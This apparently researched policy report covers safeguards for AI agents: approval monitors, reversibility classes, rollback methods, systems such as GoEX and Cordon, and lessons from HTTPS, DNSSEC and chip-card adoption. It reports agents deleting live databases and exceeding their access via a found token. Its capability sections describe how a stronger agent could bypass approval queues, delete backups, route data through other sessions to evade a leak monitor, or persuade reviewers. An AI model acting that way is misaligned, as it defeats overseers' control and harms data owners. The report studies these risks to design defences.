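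Other recoveries have been partial. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only some of the data. Guillemot had no daily backup but recovered most of his files from Git, session logs and other records.

### Holding an action for approval

Railway could have asked someone to confirm the deletion. Chan and colleagues call this kind of control an oversight layer. A monitor detects when an action needs attention, and an interface lets the user, a manager or a trusted automated system reject the action or give the agent more information. The layer can also record who approved what, which helps settle responsibility later, and the number of rejected actions could help insurers judge an agent's reliability.

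Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a monitor that requests approval when an action would be hard to reverse. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks, and compared the monitor with a simpler rule that asks before any action that changes something. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, the monitor would have paused all 29 actions, while the simpler rule would have paused 18. The other 11 were all web visits, which the monitor treats as possible leaks because a web address can carry data out.

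This added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895 across 1,209 harmless runs. But both rules produced about 1.6 requests per run, so an employee who started 100 such tasks a day would get nearly 160 requests. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a request. A replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

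People often find it easier to stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt did not tell users enough to decide. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script shows the script's name but not what its code will do.

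These counts don't show how often a person approves a harmful action, or whether the rate rises with the number of requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, proposes that developers review less closely as requests accumulate, but doesn't test this. It found that most developers thought supervising agents was demanding, even when their workload fell, and that only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

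*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions can make the outcome less safe. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions in a day. One monitor sends the reviewer 20 requests, including eight of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those eight, or about seven. Another monitor sends 200 requests, including all ten harmful ones, but the tired reviewer catches only 30% of them, or three. The result depends on how quickly the reviewer's attention falls, which the study modelled but did not measure in people.

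Automated review avoids approval fatigue but has other weaknesses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review they cannot inspect. It also cites a test in which automated systems missed some cases where agents exceeded their authority after receiving deliberately ambiguous instructions.

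### What can be undone

Approval matters most for actions that nobody can reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into those that software can undo directly, those whose effects a further step can offset (compensable actions), and those that are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and have drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | Example from the workshop | Tools |
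|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a stock level | 333 |
| Restorable | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | 31 |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel that charges a known fee to cancel | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Removing a colleague's access to an account | 39 |
| Irreversible | Emailing the customer list to a stranger | 115 |

Disclosure always belongs in the last class, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in this class.

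The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them and agreed with 75. In 67 of the other 73 cases, he rated the tool's effects as harder to undo than the draft label did, so the draft labels may overstate how easily effects can be undone. But he mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, and he helped to write the paper.

The class also depends on circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed in a plain box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a richer editor.

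MCP lets suppliers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the marks cannot show that an action is compensable or how to compensate for it. When Waghmare and Sufi classified 481 tools by these marks instead of their own labels, 118 changed class, and 20 that would have needed approval no longer did.

### Four ways to undo, and a booking that fails

Restoring a snapshot, a copy of files or data from before the agent acted, can erase other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a second person edited a different paragraph after the agent's edit, and restoring the snapshot deleted that work in all four test files. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

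A transaction keeps changes provisional until a final step, the commit, makes them all permanent. If anything fails before then, the system discards them.

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an old one, such as a refund. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to the "saga" pattern that database researchers described in 1987. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two recent versions for agents. SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

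Finally, a delay holds an action for a set time before it takes effect, as Railway's 48-hour policy does.

Suppose the workshop's owner asks the agent to arrange a trip to a trade fair. The agent completes three steps and fails on the fourth.

| Step | Result | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a train ticket | Paid $80 | Cancel for a $70 refund | A $10 fee |
| Book a hotel | Paid $240 | Cancel for free | Nothing |
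| Send the organiser the workshop's sales figures | Sent | Ask the organiser to delete them | The organiser has seen them |
| Reserve a stand | Sold out | Nothing to undo | Nothing |

Restoring a snapshot of the owner's calendar would remove the trip but leave the ticket and the hotel paid for. The compensating actions, in reverse order, would be to ask the organiser to delete the figures, then cancel the hotel and the train. The workshop would lose $10 and some confidentiality. A transaction would avoid both losses, but the train company and hotel would have to hold the bookings, and the agent would have to hold back the figures, until the stand was confirmed. Delaying the payments and the email by an hour would also work if the agent learned within that hour that the stands had sold out, though fares might rise during the wait.

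Changing the order is simpler. If the agent checks for a stand first and sends the sales figures last, the failure costs nothing.

The undoing can also fail. If the agent's computer crashes after the cancellations and restarts from an old record, the agent may book the hotel again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists such repeated actions among the hazards of agents that run continuously. Only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed provide any way to roll back.

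Merchants may resist rollback, since orders that customers can easily undo make demand harder to predict. Chan and colleagues also warn that users and developers might supervise agents less if someone else bears the cost of mistakes. They suggest making rollback available only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost, which would give users a reason to keep supervising their agents.

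### Systems that researchers have built

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people can often judge an action's result more easily than a proposed action, so an agent could act first if the user could undo the action afterwards. When the agent calls an online service, GoEX looks for a matching undo action in a table and asks a language model to write one if the table has none. It then records whether the undo worked, so that the model is wrong at most once about each action. For databases and files, GoEX can test the undo on a copy, or rely on database transactions and Git.

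Patil and colleagues accepted that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits the damage by giving the agent only the credentials its task needs. It chooses the credentials by searching the user's request for the name of a service, a crude method that developers could replace. The paper describes a design and reports no measured results.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in a queue. At the end, Cordon checks the steps as a whole, then either releases all the changes and messages or discards them all. For example, an agent investigating a fault might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could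 leak the key.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks they had built, each needing several tools. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as checks on individual tools, stopped 14 in time, noticed five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In five further tests of failed work, rollback took a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 checks.

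The result shows that checking whole tasks can catch what checks on single steps miss. Because the researchers designed both the tasks and the stand-ins, it doesn't show how often Cordon would catch a harm they had not considered. Cordon cannot recall a message after releasing it, or undo changes made by tools it does not control. It blocks such tools or records that they acted outside its reach.

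### When the agent gets better

A queue or a 48-hour delay works on any model, as long as every action has to pass through it. The PocketOS agent already went beyond the access its task required by finding a token in another file, and a more capable successor would probably find more ways to do this. The system can't roll back actions that bypass the queue, because it has no record of them.

A better agent also does more between checks. A manager who spends a minute on each change can review an agent's 50 daily changes in an evening, but would need 83 hours if a successor made 5,000 a day. Mistakes become harder to remove as more work builds on them, and a merge would leave more conflicts for people to settle.

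Approval requests may also become a weaker safeguard. A stronger agent can write more of its own code, so a prompt that names only the script is less informative. The agent may also write more persuasive requests. The study of user-authored policies removed one source of pressure on users by using prompts that describe the action without recommending approval. Cordon runs commands on a copy first to check what they change. In one test, this revealed that a routine-looking command altered the computer's remote access settings.

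If stronger models cause fewer accidents, people will need rollback less often. Rollback works well for accidents because the agent isn't trying to prevent recovery. An agent that was trying to could delete the backups first, so they need to be stored where its credentials don't give it access.

Rollback can't undo a leak. Waghmare and Sufi's monitor tightens the rules on outgoing actions after an agent has read data, but it tracks what the agent has read only within a single session. A capable agent might pass the data to another session or to a sub-agent that had read nothing sensitive. A company can limit the damage by letting an agent read customer records only while a task needs them. If the workshop's agent had standing access to those records, a successor could copy all of them before anyone shut it down.

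## Whether safeguards can be added after adoption

Delay queues, narrow credentials and rules that cancel permissions after a change of model protect people only where companies use them, and most of the protocols that agents now rely on don't include them. Building agent access early would be fairly safe if companies could add these safeguards quickly once stronger models arrived, but the case for waiting would be stronger if adding them took decades.

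Five older systems provide some evidence. Each spread mostly without a reliable way to check who was at the other end, and companies then spent years adding one.

| System and when it spread | Safeguard | Specified | Adoption now | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The web, 1990s | HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks the site's identity | Mid-1990s | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome | Free certificates and browser warnings |
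| Domain names, late 1980s | DNSSEC signs the records that turn a name into an address | 1997; current version 2005 | 7% of domains signed, 36% of lookups checked | Automation by some national registries; government mandates |
| Routing between networks, early 1990s | RPKI signs a statement of which network may announce which addresses | 2012 | 60% of routes signed, 27% of measuring points behind networks that check | Registries that sign for many networks |
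| Email, 1980s and 1990s | SPF, DKIM and DMARC check that a message comes from the domain it names | 2006, 2007 and 2012 | 58% of observed domains have a DMARC policy | Rules set by Gmail and Yahoo |
| Magnetic-stripe cards, 1970s | Chips that are hard to copy | 1996 | Over 90% of in-person card payments | Shifts in who pays for fraud |

The percentages measure different things, so they show the state of each safeguard better than they rank the five.

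### How the web got encryption

HTTPS existed for about 20 years before most page loads used it, but then it spread quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts its share of Chrome's page loads at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, with little change since.

In September 2015, Let's Encrypt issued its first publicly trusted certificate, free of charge and through automated software. The nonprofit that runs it, the Internet Security Research Group (2025), reports that it was issuing a million certificates a day by September 2018, helped by integrations with Squarespace and Shopify. A company that hosts many websites could encrypt all of them without asking each owner to do anything. Also in 2018, Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not Secure".

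The label appeared too late, after the connection had already exposed the user's data. In 2022 Chrome offered a setting that asks permission before making an insecure connection, but Google did not make it the default for everyone until October 2026. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that when a lot of traffic was unencrypted, a label was the strongest warning that would not spoil people's browsing. By the time of the change, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no permission prompt in a given week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

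Agent safeguards may be hard to add after adoption. Google could require HTTPS only once hardly anyone depended on sites without it. A shop that required a safeguard most of its agent customers lacked would lose those customers, yet the safeguard would do the most good while most agents lack it.

Some of the last websites to switch to encryption had no strong reason not to. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and found that for many of them, the change ["isn't disproportionately hard, but simply has not received attention"].

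### Signing without checking

DNSSEC is the slowest case. Huston's *Measuring the Use of DNSSEC* (2023) dates the domain name system's core specifications to November 1987, and CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts that the system's operators signed its top level, the root zone, only in 2010. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives the figures of 7% and 36% for 2025. To turn DNSSEC on, a domain's owner has to create keys and get a matching record published one level up, for example by the registry for .com. If the keys and the record don't match, the domain becomes unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures.

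CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026), by an IT manager at Huawei, tested 905 domains in 12 sectors. About 34% of government domains outside the American signing mandate used DNSSEC, compared with 20% at the largest cloud companies and 3% at sports brands. The author chose the domains himself, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The largest cloud companies almost certainly have the skill to use DNSSEC, and he blames low adoption on the work of maintaining the keys, which somebody has to do indefinitely.

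Several national registries, including those of Switzerland and Sweden, have automated the awkward step. Automating it for .com, which has 159.4 million domains, requires approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. New IETF guidelines recommend that after a change, other computers keep the new record for only 5 to 15 minutes, so that an owner can quickly undo a mistake. Cautious owners have stayed away for fear of a long outage.

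In internet routing, signing records is more common than checking them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found that 60.3% of routes in the older IPv4 address system had valid signed records in February 2026, but only 26.6% of its measuring points were behind networks that discard routes contradicting those records. Signing seems to carry little risk for a network's operator, while discarding a route by mistake can cut off customers. If signing and checking were independent, both would be present in about 16% of cases (0.603 × 0.266).

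Coverage can also jump when one organization acts for many providers. In 2026 China's national registry published records for the country's major internet providers, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81%, according to the network monitoring company Kentik.

Email shows how a powerful company can add safeguards to a system already in wide use, starting with a basic requirement. In 2022, Google began to require some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, and unauthenticated messages fell by 75%, according to its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. It set stricter rules for bulk senders in 2024. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, by Valimail, which sells email authentication services, repeats Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year.

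But bulk senders could satisfy the rules with a DMARC policy that requests no action on messages that fail. Berezin (2026) found that 46.9% of 458,467 domains with a policy requested action on failures, and that this share had fallen slightly over 30 days. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, found a higher rate. In its data, 58.1% of domains had a policy and 64.0% of those requested action, or about 37% of all the domains it observed. Both results show that many senders did only what Google required.

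Card networks used a financial incentive to get shops and banks to adopt chip cards. From October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in an American shop generally fell on the shop or the bank, whichever had not adopted chips. Petrol stations had until 2021 because new pumps were expensive. Chips made copied cards much less useful in shops, but they don't stop a thief from typing a card number into a website, and more of the fraud moved online.

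### Which pattern agent protocols resemble

Safeguards were added quickly when they had become cheap and someone who controlled a service put those without them at a disadvantage. Adoption was slow when separate organisations had to act together and a mistake could take a working service offline. Both situations occur in agent infrastructure.

Chip cards seem the closest precedent for card payments by agents. Visa and Mastercard already set the rules on disputes, so they could make an operator pay for disputed orders if it replaced the model without lowering its customers' spending limits. The operator would then have a financial reason to build in a rule that lowers the limits when the model is replaced, which MCP lacks.

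Signed web requests look more like routing and email than like web encryption. An operator can sign its agents' requests at little risk, but a shop that refuses every unsigned visitor also refuses people. Shops can't wait for unsigned visitors to become rare, as Google could with unencrypted sites, because people will go on visiting without signatures.

Passing a person's permission along a chain of agents from different companies resembles DNSSEC in that a fault at one company can break a transaction that begins at another. Cancelling a trip booked with several merchants has the same difficulty. When agents hold the keys to wallets, fewer people can insist on safeguards than in any of the five systems.

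Safeguards may be easier to add to agent infrastructure than the comparison with older systems suggests. Many of those systems ran on equipment owned by thousands of organisations, while a few companies run much of the software for agents. Shopify put agent tools on every storefront that used its standard templates, and could presumably add a check to them just as fast. MCP's maintainers published two major versions within nine months, although services have to adopt a new version before it protects anyone.

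But even the quick cases were slow compared with the pace of AI development. HTTPS took about five years to go from a minority of page loads to nearly all of them. If the leading model kept changing every seven weeks or so, it would change about 37 times in that period.

The five cases also mostly concern identity, and there are fewer precedents for adding ways to stop or undo an action. Finance has examples of both, in trading halts and credit card disputes. Writing for GovAI, Chan notes that regulation made it easier for credit card users to dispute fraudulent charges. The American law on billing disputes dates from 1974, years after the cards had spread. In both examples, a regulator had authority over a fairly small number of firms.

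### Competing standards and the bodies that could insist

No standard for agent commerce has won. AI Central counts four competing standards in under five months of 2026, though one of them, Google's AP2, dates from 2025, and the four do partly different jobs. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects merchants to use a stack of protocols and doubts that one will win. AAIF finds the overlap useful for now, because companies are testing different designs with real shops and payment networks.

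When Chan wrote his post, he saw no evidence yet that agent systems would fail to work together, but he thought companies might have reason to keep them incompatible to lock in customers. By May 2026, Munday was describing fragmented identity, payment and communication systems.

Safeguards are harder to add when there are several competing protocols. If a shop accepts agents through four protocols and three adopt a rule that agents must name their model, an operator that dislikes the rule can use the fourth. A protocol's owner may also fear that a strict rule will send merchants to a rival with looser rules. But a market that has not settled on a standard can still choose a better one.

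That choice gets more expensive with time. Each protocol has its own way of signing in, paying and tracking a purchase, so developers who switch would have to rebuild every connection they have made. AI Central thinks this will make it costly for Amazon to reverse its ban on outside agents, but does not estimate the cost. Companies that support several protocols, such as Stripe and Shopify, are better placed than any one protocol's owner to apply the same rule across protocols.

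Few other bodies could require a safeguard. Card networks can refuse payments or change who pays for losses. Large shops can turn agents away, and Cloudflare can change the defaults for the many websites it protects. Google can do a lot through Chrome, but it also builds agents and payment standards, so rivals would have reason to distrust its rules.

Governments have so far mostly offered advice. In February 2026 NIST began an initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST has no general power to make companies follow the results. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which advises companies to limit an agent's access before deployment, make people accountable for it, use technical controls and help users act responsibly.

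Such documents are useful for telling companies what to build, but DNSSEC has had a finished specification for two decades and still covers few domains. Governments have more influence when they apply a rule to their own services. A tax office could refuse any agent whose permissions survive a change of model, and AI companies that wanted its users would have to comply. Munday raises the more ambitious possibility that a central body might require agents to have verified identities, as banks must verify their customers. He also asks whether payment systems should include agent identity from the start instead of having companies add it later, and the history of email and domain names suggests they should.

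### What a delay would delay

A government or an industry body that wanted more time could hold back very different things.

| What would wait | Who could enforce it | Main cost | Where the activity might go |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents that act for people | National governments, mainly through AI companies | Useful services, and early experience of how agents fail | Models that people run themselves, and providers abroad |
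| Agent payments on permissionless rails | Stablecoin issuers, payment facilitators and exchanges | Very small purchases that cards handle badly | Cards and prepaid accounts, or other coins |
| Standing permissions, such as a monthly budget | AI companies, card networks, banks and large shops | Time spent on approvals | Saved passwords, and operators that don't join the delay |

Delaying all agents would be the hardest option to enforce and the most expensive. Millions of people already use agents such as Muse, and a ban would have to distinguish agents from older automation, such as scheduled bank transfers. The main argument for early deployment is that models would keep improving during a delay while people got no practice with them.

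Delaying only permissionless payments would disrupt much less today, because little genuine spending happens over x402. A delay would keep the small number of sellers from growing, so a stronger agent would find less to buy. It would probably work well on companies that want to obey the law, but a determined seller could still bypass the facilitators.

If governments delayed stablecoin payments by agents, where buyers went would depend on which other payment methods stayed open. If agents could still pay by card, most honest buyers would presumably do so, because cards come with more protection. Businesses that sell data for a cent a lookup might switch to prepaid accounts. Delaying card payments while stablecoins remained available would instead push buyers towards the payments that are hardest to reverse. Fraud moved online after chip cards were introduced, which is a reason not to tighten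 the better-governed system first.

A delay on standing permissions would address the inheritance problem best. Agents could still shop, and people would learn from the agents' mistakes, but a successor would not inherit a budget it could spend without asking. If each approval takes 30 seconds, a household with 100 purchases a year would spend 50 minutes a year on approvals. A company with 1,000 orders a day would spend more than eight hours a day. Companies would therefore press for exemptions first, and they would move larger sums than households. Some people would get around the delay by letting agents use their signed-in accounts.

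AI companies could agree to such a delay, but each would fear that a rival would offer the convenience instead. Card networks could impose the delay on all of these companies at once, at least for card payments. The networks would need to act soon, because OpenAI and Mesta already plan to let agents spend within limits approved in advance, and once people have these standing budgets, imposing a delay would mean taking them away.

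A delay would not produce safeguards by itself. Most of the web went without HTTPS for two decades after it became available, and companies that could not open access to agents would have fewer live systems to test controls on. A three-year delay could end with the same gaps and much stronger models if no safeguards had to be finished during it.

### Opening access when a safeguard works

Another option is to replace the date with a condition and open each kind of access only when a named safeguard passes a test. The table gives four possible conditions, using safeguards from earlier sections.

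| Access | Safeguard that has to work first | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A budget the agent can spend without asking | The limit falls when the model changes, and the issuer can block a sudden rise in total spending | The operator changes the model without warning the issuer's staff, and the limit falls before the next order |
| Sending email or files outside the company | A delay queue that the agent's credentials cannot bypass | A model stronger than those on sale tries to get around it |
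| A stablecoin wallet whose key the agent holds | A spending limit written into the wallet's smart contract, and an issuer that freezes funds on request | Staff freeze a test wallet before the agent can empty it |
| Bargaining with other companies' agents | The marketplace can pause every agent that runs a given model | A drill in which the marketplace finds and pauses them all |

Companies that want the access would then have a reason to build the safeguard, whereas a fixed delay gives them a reason to wait or lobby. A company that finished early could open early, and customers would lose only the services whose safeguards were not ready.

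A condition can be introduced in stages. APNIC advises networks to do this with route checks, first only recording the routes they would reject, then blocking some, then all. A marketplace could spend a month recording which agents don't name their model, tell their operators, and refuse those agents later. Google similarly tried Chrome's warnings on a small share of users and announced the default a year in advance. It also exempted addresses on private networks, where a secure certificate is hard to get.

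Someone would have to decide whether each test had been passed, and decide again whenever a much stronger model appeared. Waiting for approval can also delay a safeguard. Domain registries in several countries have shown that DNSSEC automation works, but the .com registry is still waiting for ICANN's permission to use it. A large shop might write a test that only its own agent could pass, so the body that sets the tests should not sell agents.

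The wording of the condition also matters. Gmail required senders to have a policy, and many published one that does nothing. A rule that agents must have a spending limit could likewise lead to limits too high to stop anything. The test has to attempt a bad action and check that the safeguard blocks it, using a sum of money or a set of files small enough to lose.

Conditions like these are practical for cards, large shops and company software, where someone controls access. They are much weaker on permissionless rails, because an issuer can refuse to freeze-test a wallet but cannot prevent an agent from creating one. There, a government could at most put conditions on the companies around the blockchain, such as issuers, facilitators and exchanges, and accept that a determined operator might avoid them.
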